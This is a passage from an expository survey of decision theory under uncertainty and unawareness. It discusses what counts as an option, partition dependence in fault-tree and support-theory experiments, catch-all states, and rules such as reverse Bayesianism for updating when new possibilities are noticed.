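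Being certain that one can do something can also be too weak a condition for treating it as an option. In one of Schwarz's examples, someone has two berries in front of her and knows that one is a blueberry and the other is poisonous, but not which is which. She can be certain that she is able to eat the blueberry, because she can eat either berry. But "eat the blueberry" is useless as an option, since its expected utility leaves out the danger of picking the wrong berry. Schwarz therefore considers a stricter condition, that she could become certain she is doing something just by deciding to do it. Hardly any ordinary action meets this condition, because even someone who decides to raise her arm can't rule out sudden paralysis.

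Hedden proposes that an agent's options are the decisions she can make now. This gives the right answer for Jane and a reasonable one for the second hiker, who reasons well from a false belief and gets wet. Procrastinate has a single list of decisions, so the conflict disappears. On Michael Bratman's theory, which Hedden uses as an illustration, nobody can decide to do something he believes he would fail to do even if he decided to. On this theory, Procrastinate cannot decide to accept and write, and he should decide to decline.

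But people can be wrong about which decisions they are able to make. In *Options Must Be External*, Koon (2020) imagines an imp who secretly prevents a man from deciding to invest his savings. The man can still decide to buy lottery tickets or to jump into a woodchipper. Hedden thinks that practical rationality makes no demands on someone who can't choose what looks best to him. Koon answers that jumping into the woodchipper would still be irrational. Similarly, someone about to be hit by a bus she hasn't seen may have no time to decide anything, even though someone in the same state of mind with no bus coming would have time. Koon concludes that what an agent can choose always depends partly on the world outside her mind. Koon instead proposes that each option specifies in fine detail how the agent will move every muscle and direct every mental faculty she controls.

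Schwarz objects that ordinary descriptions of decisions are too coarse. A marksman adjusting his aim chooses among thousands of slightly different positions. The description "decide to shoot at the target" covers nearly all of them, and he couldn't describe any one precisely enough to distinguish it from the positions closest to it.

Schwarz's solution is to give each possible decision its own label, which doesn't represent any way the world might be. He still calls these labels "option propositions" because the agent can assign probabilities to them. His example is a robot that has a label for each command it can send to its motors and learns from experience what tends to follow each one. It might assign a probability of 0.8 to moving left after a certain command and 0.2 to staying put, and then change both to 0.5 when the floor is slippery.

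For the hikers, one label stands for whatever inner state would lead them to enter the water. Jane thinks this state has an even chance of getting her across, and the second hiker is certain that it will get her across. The second hiker's mistake is now an ordinary false belief about consequences, which she can correct by learning more about creeks. This works better than listing "cross the creek" as an option, though the case of the imp remains a problem. Schwarz is inclined to set such cases aside and apply decision theory only where the agent can make every decision on her list.

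### The option that nobody listed

In Schwarz's model, every decision has a label, so in a sense the list of options is complete. But an agent may have no idea what some of her decisions would lead to. The conservationist could have ordered a targeted chemical by phone, but it never occurred to her. Schwarz thinks that simplified lists are usually harmless because the missing details rarely affect the choice. This is right for details such as exactly how someone picks a berry, but less convincing when the list omits a whole plan that the agent hasn't thought of.

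The conference abstract *Options as mentalia* (2026) defines an option as a mental representation of a course of behaviour that the agent takes to be feasible for herself. Someone can therefore lack the option of becoming a doctor because she has never imagined it, or because she can easily imagine it but doesn't believe that someone like her could do it. Information may be enough to help in the first case, but in the second she also has to change her view of what she can do.

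This is a plausible account of how people choose, but it makes it easy for an action to count as the best option. Under this account, the chemical was not an option for the conservationist, so she can't have overlooked a better one. Koon's theory allows the opposite problem, in which an agent has an excellent option she knows nothing about and seems to deserve blame for missing it. To avoid this, Koon suggests counting as options only actions that the agent ought to believe she can perform, given her evidence. The conservationist could then be at fault for missing a chemical described in a report on her desk, but not one that required an unknown branch of chemistry.

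Whichever theory is right, an unlisted option has a limited effect on the calculation. With possible damage to native plants included, releasing the moth had an expected utility of −4.58 and the status quo had 0. Suppose the chemical has a 70 per cent chance of a result worth 8 and a 30 per cent chance of one worth −2, for an expected utility of 5. Adding it to the table doesn't change the other two numbers, because each option's expected utility is calculated from its own row. The status quo is still better than the moth, but the chemical is now the best choice.

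The exceptions are new options that change the value of the old ones, as the small apple did for the polite guest, or reveal something about the world, as the offer of cocaine did. Otherwise, a maximiser whose list of options is incomplete can still claim to have chosen the best of those she considered. An unlisted state can undermine even that claim, because it can change the expected utility of every option on the list. She also can't tell from the table how much she has given up by missing an option. The chemical would have gained her 5, but another unlisted option might have gained her 500.

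An option whose consequences are vague can lead the conservationist to choose it over a better one on her list, whereas an unlisted option only deprives her of the chance to do better. Suppose she lists "hire an entomologist to find a safer insect", with little idea of what would come of it. She guesses that it is worth 6, when a better-informed estimate would be −3. She will then choose it over the chemical and do worse than if she had used the chemical.

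She can't fix the list by adding "do something else", because nobody can do something else without doing something in particular. She can put off the decision and look for more options, but that is also an option with vague consequences, and the cactus keeps spreading while she looks.

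## How the list of possibilities changes probability judgements

### The principle of indifference

Lumping states together no longer leaves expected utilities unchanged if the agent gets her probabilities from the list itself.

The principle of indifference, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed in the 18th century, gives every possibility on an agent's list the same probability if she has no reason to think one likelier than another. Suppose someone is about to draw a ball from an urn and knows only that it will be red, blue or green. Red has a probability of 1/2 if she lists "red" and "not red", but 1/3 if she lists the three colours, even though both lists are accurate and her knowledge of the urn is the same.

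The difference can reverse a choice. The utilities in this table come from Gustafsson's (2022) *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, and the colours are added.

| | Red | Blue or green | Expected utility, two states listed | Expected utility, three states listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bet | 8 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Second bet | 1 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

Binmore considers this fatal to the principle. He asks why, if we know nothing about the states, we should treat two duplicates of one state as separate and equally likely.

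Gustafsson replies that the objection proves too much, because it also rules out every plausible rival. We would like a rule for choosing without probabilities to meet five conditions:

- The agent's ranking is transitive.
- Adding another option doesn't change how she ranks two options, x and y.
- If x is at least as good as y in every state and better in some state, she prefers x.
- If x and y differ only in that two states have swapped outcomes, and neither state seems likelier to her, she is indifferent between x and y.
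- Splitting a state into two duplicates doesn't change her ranking.

No rule can meet all five. Consider three more bets on the same urn:

| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Bet 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Bet 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Suppose a ball is red, blue or green. Bet 1 wins if it is red, bet 2 if it is blue or green, and bet 3 if it is red or blue. If the agent lists only "red" and "not red", bets 1 and 2 differ only by swapping those two possibilities, so she is indifferent between them. Splitting "not red" into blue and green must not change that. Bets 2 and 3 differ only by swapping red and green, so she is indifferent between those too, and must therefore be indifferent between bets 1 and 3. But she should prefer bet 3 to bet 1, because it is better if the ball is blue and no worse otherwise.

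Gustafsson would give up the condition about splitting states. People have also challenged some of the other conditions, and the polite guest's choices violate the one about added options. But Schwarz points out in *Gustafsson on decision-making under ignorance* that we can apply the argument to someone who cares only about her immediate pleasure, so that manners don't affect her choices. Schwarz thinks the argument instead shows that nobody can choose sensibly without probabilities. Whichever of them is right, someone who wants to use the principle of indifference still has to find the right list of possibilities.

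### Looking for the right list

Gustafsson considers treating two states as distinct if and only if some possible option has different outcomes in them. Two outcomes count as the same only if rationality requires indifference between them. The test has to cover all possible options because, if it covered only the available ones, adding an option could change the list of states and so the ranking of the existing options. The drawback, which Gustafsson acknowledges, is that this creates a huge number of states. For almost any way of splitting a state in two, someone could design a bet that pays differently in each part.

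Schwarz objects that counting all these states can give terrible advice. Someone who has seen 1,000 ravens, all black, can bet £1 on whether the next one will be black. There are many more ways for a raven not to be black than to be black, so giving each state an equal probability favours betting against black. Gustafsson could answer that the rule applies only to states that don't already have probabilities, and that seeing 1,000 black ravens is enough to supply one. That seems fair, but then something other than the rule has to determine the probability from those observations.

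Another version of the principle, based on a proposal by the philosopher Roger White, gives two possibilities equal probability only when the evidence is neutral between them. The evidence isn't neutral between a black raven and a green one, so this version avoids the bad advice. Schwarz thinks it may work if we can keep dividing the possibilities until the evidence is neutral between all of them. But it no longer helps an agent who is truly ignorant, because she has to judge what her evidence supports before she can apply it. The conservationist would have to decide whether her evidence is neutral between a moth that eats nothing of importance and one that eats native plants, and she knows little that would help her decide.

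### The car that won't start

People's probability estimates depend on the list of possibilities in front of them, even though few people consciously divide probability into equal shares. Engineers often work from a *fault tree*, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. They need such diagrams most for technologies with little track record, where they can't count past failures.

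Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested whether people notice what a fault tree leaves out. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes three groups of college students who saw fault trees for a car that won't start. One group's tree had six branches (battery, starting system, ignition system, fuel system, other engine problems, and mischief) plus "all other problems". The other two groups saw trees missing three of those six branches. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each category caused.

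In the tree without starting, ignition and mischief, "all other problems" should have absorbed their share. It only about doubled, which gives roughly these figures:

| | Battery, fuel and other engine problems | Starting, ignition and mischief | All other problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full tree | 53 | 39 | 8 |
| Short tree, if people had adjusted fully | 53 | Not shown | 47 |
| Short tree, actual estimates | About 84 | Not shown | About 16 |

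People assigned only about 8 of the 39 failures from the missing branches to "all other problems" and the rest to the branches still shown. In a second study, people who saw a short tree also gave a lower overall probability that the car would fail to start.

The students might have inferred that any missing branches were minor, because the instructions described the listed ones as "major deficiencies". But the instructions also warned that the categories probably didn't cover everything, and that inference is a weaker excuse for people who know cars. When the experimenters repeated the study with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience, the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students.

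Expertise seems to help in some cases. In an experiment in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased by a shortened tree than people who knew less. But even the more knowledgeable people didn't adjust fully for what was missing.

### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explain such results by attaching probabilities to descriptions of events instead of to the events themselves. Each description A has a degree of support, s(A), which measures how strong the evidence for it seems. As Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, set out the theory, when exactly one of A and B is true, the judged probability of A is its share of the total support:

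P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

If A describes in general terms what "A₁ or A₂" spells out, then

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

For example, "Joe will fly to Miami this year" has no more support than "Joe will fly to Miami this year for business or for pleasure", and usually less. Spelling out the two purposes may remind people of one they had overlooked, or make both more vivid. Judging each purpose separately tends to raise the total further.

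Suppose five films are up for an Oscar and each has a support of 1. Someone judging the first film's chances compares it with "one of the others", which lumps four films together and might have a support of only 2 instead of 4. She then gives the first film a probability of 1/3. If she does the same for each film, her probabilities add up to 5/3. Many studies have found totals above 1, among experts as well as laypeople. When people compare just two possibilities, the two judgements usually add up to 1, so the excess doesn't come from a general bias towards whichever possibility the question names.

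More information can push the total of people's probability judgements further above 1. In an experiment that Brenner and Koehler describe, people read about a murder with five suspects and judged how likely each one was to be guilty. The total exceeded 1 by more when the description gave stronger evidence against all five, probably because someone looking at a strong case against one suspect gives less thought to the others individually.

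In the fault-tree experiment, the formula implies that the causes under "all other problems" in the short tree had only about a fifth of the support they had in the full tree. But breaking something into parts can also make it seem less likely. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* reports that when people were given an outcome's probability, they judged the outcome less likely if they read the probability in several parts than if they read a single total. The effect was strong among those who didn't mention the total when explaining their answers, and there was no sign of it among those who did.

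### The pull towards equal shares

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found that people's probability estimates are biased towards equal probabilities for the categories the analyst has chosen. They suggest that a typical assessor starts by giving every category the same probability (an "ignorance prior") and then adjusts too little for what she knows. This leads to *partition dependence*, in which the probability people assign to an event depends on how the analyst has divided up the alternatives.

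Even wording that only hints at a division can have this effect. "Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week" suggests two possibilities, that it will or it won't. "The hottest day next week will be Sunday" suggests seven. In 2003, Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich found that people's estimates followed the suggested division. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of Fox and Rottenstreich's studies with 603 Americans. The table shows the median estimates, with the equal share for each wording in brackets.

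| Event | Wording that suggests "it will or it won't" | Wording that suggests a longer list |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day of the week | 24% (50%) | 15% (14%) |
| Michigan wins a scoring title among seven lacrosse teams | 20% (50%) | 15% (14%) |
| IBM has the biggest rise among 30 stocks | 10% (50%) | 5% (3%) |
| The warmest day of the week is a weekday | 60% (50%) | 71% (71%) |
| A particular applicant gets a job offer | 70% (50%) | 50% (10%) |

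In the weekday question, the longer list should *raise* the estimate, because five of the seven days are weekdays. It did, so the second wording doesn't simply make people more cautious. For the job offer, people knew that the firm would hire 10 of its 100 applicants and had read part of a letter recommending this applicant, yet the wording still affected their estimates. But most of the effects were smaller than in 2003, and the difference for IBM could easily have been due to chance.

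Ding and Feldman also offered a hypothetical choice between $10 for sure and $50 if IBM had the biggest rise. In the original study, in which some participants were paid according to their choices, 23 per cent took the bet with the first wording and 11 per cent with the second. In the replication, the figures were 21.0 and 23.8 per cent, which do not differ reliably.

This is some evidence that the wording affects judgements more than choices, but it is a weak test. The experimenters used the only event for which the wording hadn't reliably changed judgements either. Also, someone who maximises expected money should take the bet only if she thinks IBM's chance is above 20 per cent. The median estimates under the two wordings were 10 and 5 per cent, so most people's estimates favoured the $10 either way.

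### Maximising on someone else's list

An agent who acts on her estimates can choose differently depending on how someone else drew up the list. Suppose a driver's estimates match the averages in the fault-tree experiment. She can buy a repair kit that deals with battery, fuel and other engine problems, or breakdown cover that deals with any fault but takes longer. For illustration, the kit has a utility of 10 if she has one of those three problems and 0 otherwise, and the cover has a utility of 7 whatever the fault.

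The kit has an expected utility of about 5.3 with the full tree, so she buys the cover, but about 8.4 with the short tree, so she buys the kit. Her probabilities add up to 1 both times, and her preferences over the items on each list can satisfy all of Savage's axioms. A company that sells repair kits could get her to buy one just by printing the short tree, without saying anything false.

Unlike the conservationist's first table, the driver's covers every possibility, because "all other problems" includes whatever the branches leave out. Her mistake is in the probability she assigns to that category.

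She can also lose money for certain. While looking at the short tree, she should be willing to sell a ticket for £16 that pays £100 if the fault lies outside the three listed branches. If the buyer then shows her the full tree, she should be willing to buy the ticket back for £47, which leaves her £31 worse off whatever is wrong with the car.

A defender of maximising can say that the maximiser learned something from the longer tree and was right to change her price. That answer works for someone who had never heard of ignition systems, but not for a mechanic, who already knew about them. A better reply is that she should have assigned probabilities to the most detailed list she could make, then added them up to get the probabilities for the shorter one. This is hard to fault as a criterion, but it requires her to do from memory what the mechanics failed to do.

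### Prompts, second lists and corrections

The most direct remedy is to prompt people with causes they may have overlooked. The full fault tree did this, and people then attributed 39 per cent of the failures to the three branches missing from the short tree. But prompting can overcorrect. *Medicine in words and numbers* describes three cases in which people judged the probabilities of competing diagnoses. Some saw two named diagnoses and a catch-all, while others saw the catch-all broken into specific diagnoses. The totals exceeded 100 per cent with both lists, and by more with the longer one.

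Adjusting the probabilities afterwards so that they add up to 100% doesn't fully solve this, because the categories described in most detail can still get too large a share. An adviser who divides the moth's possible harms into ten kinds but groups its benefits into one may lead the conservationist to overestimate the harms and reject a good plan. Describing both in similar detail would be fairer, though someone still has to judge what counts as similar.

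Another remedy is to estimate the same probability from several lists. If one option comes out best on all of them, the choice of list doesn't matter much. If the estimates conflict, as the driver's do, she at least knows that her choice depends on how someone divided the causes. Averaging the estimates works less well, because the average depends on which lists she includes. The two lists for the urn give red an average probability of 5/12, and adding a third could change it.

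If the pull towards equal shares is regular enough, an analyst can also measure and remove it. Suppose someone believes that ignition faults cause 10 per cent of failures and starting-system faults 20 per cent, but her answer to each yes-or-no question is a weighted average, with 40 per cent of the weight on fifty-fifty and 60 per cent on what she believes. She says 26 per cent for ignition, 32 per cent for the starting system and 38 per cent for "one or the other". The first two answers add up to 58, which is 20 more than the third, and this difference equals the amount the pull adds to each answer. Subtracting 20 from 26 leaves 6, and dividing by 0.6 recovers the 10 per cent she believes.

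Preliminary tests suggest that corrections based on this idea make estimates depend less on the list. But the corrections rely on the pull being about equally strong for every question, and in Ding and Feldman's data it was clear in the job offer question and hard to detect in the IBM question.

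## Possibilities the decision-maker has not thought of

### Uncertainty and unawareness

An analyst can correct the probability of an ignition fault only if somebody has listed ignition faults as a possibility. A driver who wonders whether her ignition has failed is uncertain about it, but one who has never heard of ignition systems is unaware of the possibility and can't give it any probability. Steele and Stefánsson count an agent as aware of a possibility only if she could take it into account in her decision without first gathering evidence or thinking further.

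An agent who doesn't suspect that she is unaware of something treats her decision table as complete. An agent who does suspect it is in a state that the economists Walker and Dietz call "conscious unawareness", and her suspicion can affect her choice even though she can't say what she has missed. Steele and Stefánsson think people can learn when to be suspicious. Someone whose lists of possibilities have turned out to be incomplete in novel or complicated situations has reason to expect the same in the next such situation. When scientists first sent information between computers in the late 1960s, hardly anyone could have foreseen the smartphone, but people who knew how earlier inventions had turned out could have expected surprises.

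### A list that grows twice

Steele and Stefánsson describe a tenant who hears that her rent may go up and wonders whether to buy a flat instead. At first she thinks only about the rent. Then she realises that her landlord may sell the flat, which would leave her homeless if she were still renting. Finally she hears that the central bank may raise interest rates, which would affect her only if she had bought.

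| What she has thought of | Possibilities if she rents | Possibilities if she buys | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rent | Rent rises; rent doesn't rise | The same two | 4 |
| The rent and a sale | Rent rises; rent doesn't rise; flat sold | The same three | 6 |
| The rent, a sale and interest rates | The same three | Each of the three, with or without a rise in interest rates | 9 |

Thinking of the sale is an *expansion* of her awareness, because it adds a possibility that none of the old ones covered. Thinking of interest rates is a *refinement*, because it splits possibilities she already had. Steele and Stefánsson make this distinction precise by writing each possibility as a list of the basic facts that hold in it. An expansion produces more lists, none of them longer than before, whereas a refinement makes at least some of them longer, so that "buys, rent rises" becomes "buys, rent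 rises, interest rates rise". Many real discoveries both expand and refine awareness.

Her choice can change each time she considers another possibility. Suppose that renting is worth 4 if the rent rises and 10 if it doesn't, with even odds, and that buying is worth 6. Renting has an expected utility of 7, so she should rent. Now suppose she considers a sale that would leave her homeless if she rented, an outcome she values at −10. If she gives the sale a probability of 0.2 and each of the original states 0.4, the expected utility of renting falls to 3.6, so she should buy. If she then considers an even chance that interest rates will rise, which would make buying worth −1, the expected utility of buying falls to 2.5, so she should rent.

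She wrote 6 with only the current interest rate in mind. If 6 had been the right average over both rates, the refinement would not have changed the expected utility of buying.

### A column for the unknown

A tenant who has changed her mind twice might reasonably suspect that her list is still too short. Steele and Stefánsson show how a maximiser can allow for that suspicion, using the example of solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere, as large volcanic eruptions do. Nobody has tried it on anywhere near the necessary scale, and even the Solar Radiation Management Governance Initiative admits that most of the side effects are unknown.

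In this invented example, a policy-maker who suspects she has missed a possibility adds a last column to her table, headed "??".

| | Cools as planned (0.5) | Cools but causes severe smog (0.3) | ?? (0.2) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spray | 10 | 2 | −40 | −2.4 |
| Don't spray | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Spraying is better in both of the events she can name, and if she considered only those two, it would have an expected utility of 7. She rejects it because of the value she places on the last column. She is still maximising expected utility, so someone wary of the unknown doesn't have to give up the rule.

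The zero in the bottom row of that column is an assumption, though. Continued warming may also have bad consequences that nobody has thought of. If not spraying is worth −15 in the unknown event, its expected utility is −3, and spraying is the better choice again. Caution about the unknown favours doing nothing only if the unknown consequences of doing nothing are less bad than those of acting.

Unknown possibilities can also be good. Part of the appeal of a film festival is the chance of discovering a genre one has never heard of, yet people can still compare going to a festival with staying at home. Steele and Stefánsson regard this as an ordinary kind of reasoning. A commuter deciding whether to cycle may allow for "some unusual road incident" without considering whether it would be a collision or an attack by magpies. She leaves out the details because she thinks they don't matter to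 her choice, whereas the policy-maker thinks the details she has left out may matter a great deal.

A listed event can also include possibilities the policy-maker has not thought of. The policy-maker might split "severe smog" into "severe smog and otherwise business as usual" and "severe smog and something else", which puts a small "??" inside the smog column.

An observer can partly infer what the policy-maker thinks of the unknown event from her choice. If she prefers spraying in every listed event but rejects it overall, she must expect spraying to do much worse than not spraying in the unlisted one. But the observer can't separate how likely she thinks that event is from how bad she thinks spraying would be in it. If not spraying is worth 0 in every event, she will refuse to spray if the unknown event has a probability of 0.5 and spraying is worth less than −7 in it, or if the probability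 is 0.01 and spraying is worth less than −693. A suitable entry under "??" could justify almost any choice, so the column is useful as advice only if she has some basis for the numbers in it.

### Pricing the unknown

Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, prove a representation theorem for agents who expect to discover outcomes they can't yet describe. They add an outcome *x*, meaning "none of the above", to the list of known outcomes. A state specifies which outcome each action would lead to. With two medicines that can each succeed, fail or do something unforeseen, there are nine states, and in four of them neither medicine leads to *x*.

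To derive a utility for *x*, Karni and Vierø need the agent's preferences over options that pay *x*, and they want these options to be feasible. They therefore let options pay *x* only in states where something new appears. For example, a bet can pay "an outcome nobody has thought of" if one of the medicines does something unforeseen, because the agent gets whatever has turned up. It can't pay that if both medicines succeed, because there is then nothing new to pay out. This restriction spares the agent from ranking an option that produces the unknown in every state, which would be even stranger than Savage's omelet made with a rotten egg.

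Her preferences over these options satisfy seven axioms if and only if she maximises expected utility with a single probability function over all the states, a utility for each known outcome, and a utility for *x*. A high utility for *x* indicates excitement about the unknown, and a low one indicates fear. If she gives the states containing *x* zero probability, she is an ordinary expected utility maximiser.

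Suppose that success is worth 1 and failure 0. An old medicine works 60 per cent of the time and has never done anything unforeseen. A new one works 70 per cent of the time, fails 20 per cent of the time and does something unforeseen, *x*, in the remaining 10 per cent. The old medicine has an expected utility of 0.6, and the new one has 0.7 plus a tenth of the utility of *x*. The patient should therefore take the new medicine unless she assigns *x* a utility below −1, which would make the gap between *x* and failure larger than the gap between failure and success.

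In this model, *x* has the same utility whichever medicine it comes from. That is a considerable simplification, because someone might reasonably fear the unknown effects of an operation more than those of a pill. The theorem also doesn't help the patient decide whether −1 is too low.

### Whether "everything else" means anything

Many philosophers doubt that anyone can sensibly assign a probability to a catch-all. Wesley Salmon wrote of its "utter intractability", and Richard Bradley asked on what basis we could choose a number for something we know nothing about. De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, reconstructs their argument roughly as follows.

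1. Nobody can specify what a catch-all contains.
2. If we can't specify what a proposition contains, we can't tell how the evidence bears on it, so we have no basis for giving it a probability.
3. A theory of rational belief should do without propositions whose probability we have no basis for judging.
4. So it should do without catch-alls.

De Canson mainly argues against step 2. Suppose someone receives a wrapped book and can think of only two kinds, novels and poetry collections. If she knows the giver loves experimental literature, she has good reason to think the book is probably neither, even though she can't say what else it might be. A physicist who knows how many successful theories have later turned out to be false has a similar reason to expect that the true theory is one nobody has thought of yet.

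Step 1 is also less clear than it looks. A layperson who hears that the candidates for a theory of fundamental physics are supersymmetry, quantum gravity and "something else" may understand the first two no better than the last. De Canson objects to step 3, arguing that evidence about familiar propositions is often hard to interpret too. For example, the book's recipient may have no idea whether a novel is more likely than a poetry collection.

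Steele and Stefánsson partly accept this. They agree that an agent can think about "whatever I may have missed", and the geoengineering table relies on such a thought. They call this a *subjective* catch-all and distinguish it from an *objective* one, which would cover every other way the world might be. They doubt that anyone can grasp an objective catch-all, and they don't want to attribute even a subjective one to an agent who doesn't suspect she has missed anything. Such an agent's probabilities add up to 1 over the possibilities she has in mind.

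De Canson, in *On Algebra Relativisation*, argues that this has an absurd consequence. Someone choosing a film can think of only two genres, thrillers and comedies. If these have a total probability of 1, she should be willing to bet her life that the film is one or the other. But failing to think of a third genre is different from believing that there can't be one, and only someone who believes that there are no other genres could rationally take the bet. De Canson would therefore include a catch-all whenever the agent's list leaves out something she considers possible, even if she isn't thinking about it at the time.

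A defender of Steele and Stefánsson could reply that being asked to bet their life would make almost anyone suspicious, and that a suspicious agent has a subjective catch-all. But this reply only covers bets that somebody announces. The conservationist who released a moth based on a two-column table was also making a large bet that the moth would do nothing the table didn't list, and nobody pointed this out to her.

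On de Canson's account, the decision-maker's first table was already wrong by her own standards, unless she would have said that nothing else could happen. On Steele and Stefánsson's account, the table was fine until she suspected that it left something out. De Canson's account seems the better standard for judging her choice, because it doesn't reward her for failing to wonder what she had missed. Steele and Stefánsson's is a more accurate record of how she reasoned. Neither account gives her a probability for the catch-all, and de Canson's examples work because the agent knows something relevant, such as the giver's taste in books.

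### Where the utility comes from

The recipient may be confident that her present is neither a novel nor a book of poems and still have no idea whether she will enjoy it. Calculating expected value requires a utility for the catch-all as well as a probability.

Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, suggest a way to find one. They are replying to the philosopher Laurie Paul, who argued that people can't choose rationally whether to become parents, because they can't know beforehand what it will be like for them. Steele and Stefánsson agree that a prospective parent can't list all the relevant possibilities. There may be a kind of tiredness she has never thought of, or she may not realise how much it will matter to her whether her child is sociable. But she can ask how she would judge parenthood if she were aware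 of these things and otherwise the same person. If she isn't sure, she can take an average over the possible answers:

v(outcome) = Σᵢ P(vᵢ⁺) · vᵢ⁺(outcome)

Each vᵢ⁺ is a way she might value the outcome once she is more aware, and P(vᵢ⁺) is the probability that she will value it that way. If she thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that she will value the unknown part of parenthood at 10 and a 30 per cent chance that she will value it at −5, she should value it at 5.5 now. This simple version assumes that she doesn't expect her probabilities for the listed events to change as well.

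She can look for evidence in the experiences of people who already have children and in how similar decisions turned out in the past. The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin have proposed a rule of this sort for environmental interventions, where they assume that unexpected results are always bad. Steele and Stefánsson would use narrower categories, such as career changes, where surprises may be moderately good about as often as moderately bad.

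They reject Karni and Vierø's suggestion that the utility of the unknown expresses how someone feels about encountering it. If spraying the stratosphere ruined harvests, the damage would have little to do with how the policy-maker felt about encountering the unknown. This objection counts against that interpretation of the utility, but not against Karni and Vierø's theorem, which holds equally well if the utility is a considered estimate.

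Past surprises are an imperfect guide for two reasons. The agent has to decide which cases count as similar, and the conservationist would get different answers from "animals brought in to control pests" and "insects that feed on a single plant". The records may also be too short to include the worst cases. Suppose one release in 200 ends in a disaster worth −10,000. Disasters then lower the average value of a release by 50, but a record of 20 releases has about a 90 per cent chance of containing none. An agent who relied on a record with no disasters would estimate the average very poorly because it leaves out that loss of 50, even though their estimate of ordinary surprises would be reasonable.

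### Keeping the old ratios

Once the agent discovers a new possibility, she has to assign it a probability. The usual Bayesian rule for learning, conditionalisation, doesn't help. Under that rule, someone who learns E gives a proposition A the probability she previously gave it on the assumption that E was true. But an agent who had never thought of E had no probabilities on that assumption.

The best-known proposal is *reverse Bayesianism*, which Karni and Vierø introduced in 2013. For any two old possibilities A and B that exclude each other, the agent should keep the ratio of their probabilities:

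P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B)

P is her probability before the discovery and P⁺ is her probability after it. The conservationist followed this rule when she added a column for native plants and lowered her probabilities for the original states from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.51 and 0.34. If she later ruled out the new state and conditionalised, she would return to 0.6 and 0.4, so the rule seems like Bayesian learning in reverse.

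The rule is attractive because it changes the decision-maker's probabilities no more than it has to. If the tenant thinks her new neighbours are twice as likely to be noisy as quiet, discovering that her landlord may sell gives her no reason to change that ratio. Steele and Stefánsson argue that some other discoveries would give her a reason to change it.

In one of their examples, a man sees his partner go into his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working. He thinks they are probably having an affair, though they may just be good friends. Then someone suggests that they are planning a surprise party for his birthday. Suppose he first gave an affair a probability of 0.8 and friendship 0.2, and now thinks there is an even chance of a party. If they are planning a party, he takes them to be friends. If they aren't, he keeps his original odds. The probability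 of an affair is then 0.4 and the probability of friendship is 0.6, so the ratio has gone from 4:1 to 2:3. This change isn't unreasonable, because the new possibility favours one of the old ones.

He could still follow a weaker rule, which Steele and Stefánsson call Awareness Rigidity. His odds stay at 4:1 on the assumption that there is no party, which is how he saw things before. But Anna Mahtani gives a counterexample to this rule too. Someone is about to see the toss of a fair ten-pence coin and believes that the tails side always shows a lion, so she gives heads and "lion" a probability of 0.5 each. She then becomes aware that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. If she gives Stonehenge a probability of 0.05, "lion" should fall to 0.45 and heads should stay at 0.5. Under the rule, she would keep the old ratio and give heads and "lion" 0.475 each, which would make tails more likely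 than heads even though she knows the coin is fair.

A defender of reverse Bayesianism could say that these people first become aware of a possibility, keeping their ratios fixed, and then quickly learn something from it. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial, because nothing happens after the change in awareness that could count as learning. The coin example supports them, since the observer knew all along that the coin was fair and has no reason to think, even briefly, that it is biased.

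Steele and Stefánsson restrict the rule. In their version, the ratio of A's probability to B's stays the same if the new possibility favours neither of them and if their probabilities, assuming things are as the agent previously thought, haven't changed. This follows from the probability calculus, so it describes when reverse Bayesianism holds without adding a requirement. The restricted rule applies to the noisy neighbours but not to the affair. The agent has to judge for herself whether a discovery is relevant.

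### Savage's theorem with a changing table

Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem under changing awareness*, extends Savage's result to agents whose lists of states and outcomes both change. The agent may leave things out, like a planner who chooses a site for a nuclear power plant without considering a tsunami. She may also describe things too coarsely, like a planner who considers a tsunami but not which direction it might come from. Dietrich treats each state of awareness as a separate table of the kind Savage used. If the agent's preferences satisfy six axioms, she maximises expected utility in every table, and three rules connect her numbers from one table to the next:

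- The utilities of outcomes that appear in both tables can change only in their zero point and unit.
- The probabilities of events built from states that appear in both tables keep their ratios.
- Enough events, such as the results of coin tosses, have the same probability in every table.

When awareness never changes, this reduces to Savage's own theorem.

The second rule is close to reverse Bayesianism, but it applies only to states that have stayed the same. It allows the suspicious partner to change his mind, because "good friends" now includes a state in which the friends are planning a party. In the coin example, the rule's effect depends on how we describe the observer's original states. If they were "heads" and "lion", both remain after the discovery, and she has to keep them equally likely. If they were "heads" and "tails", the discovery splits "tails", and the probability of "lion"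 can fall to 0.45. Both descriptions fit someone who thought that tails and lions always went together, but only the second lets her treat the coin as fair.

The three rules also allow the kind of inconsistency found in the fault-tree experiments. Dietrich imagines someone who thinks each of two countries is unlikely to attack the other, but who thinks "war" between them is likely when she doesn't consider how it might start. She might give each attack a probability of 0.05 and war a probability of 0.4, although a war would have to begin with one of those attacks. She breaks none of the rules, because "war" is a state in one table and the two attacks are states in another.

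Dietrich defines a stricter, "classical" agent who avoids this. She gives an event the same probability however she describes it, and values a coarse outcome at the average of the finer outcomes within it. But Dietrich doubts that someone could base her values on finer outcomes she isn't aware of. The conservationist faced the same difficulty with her two-column table.

### Expecting to change one's mind

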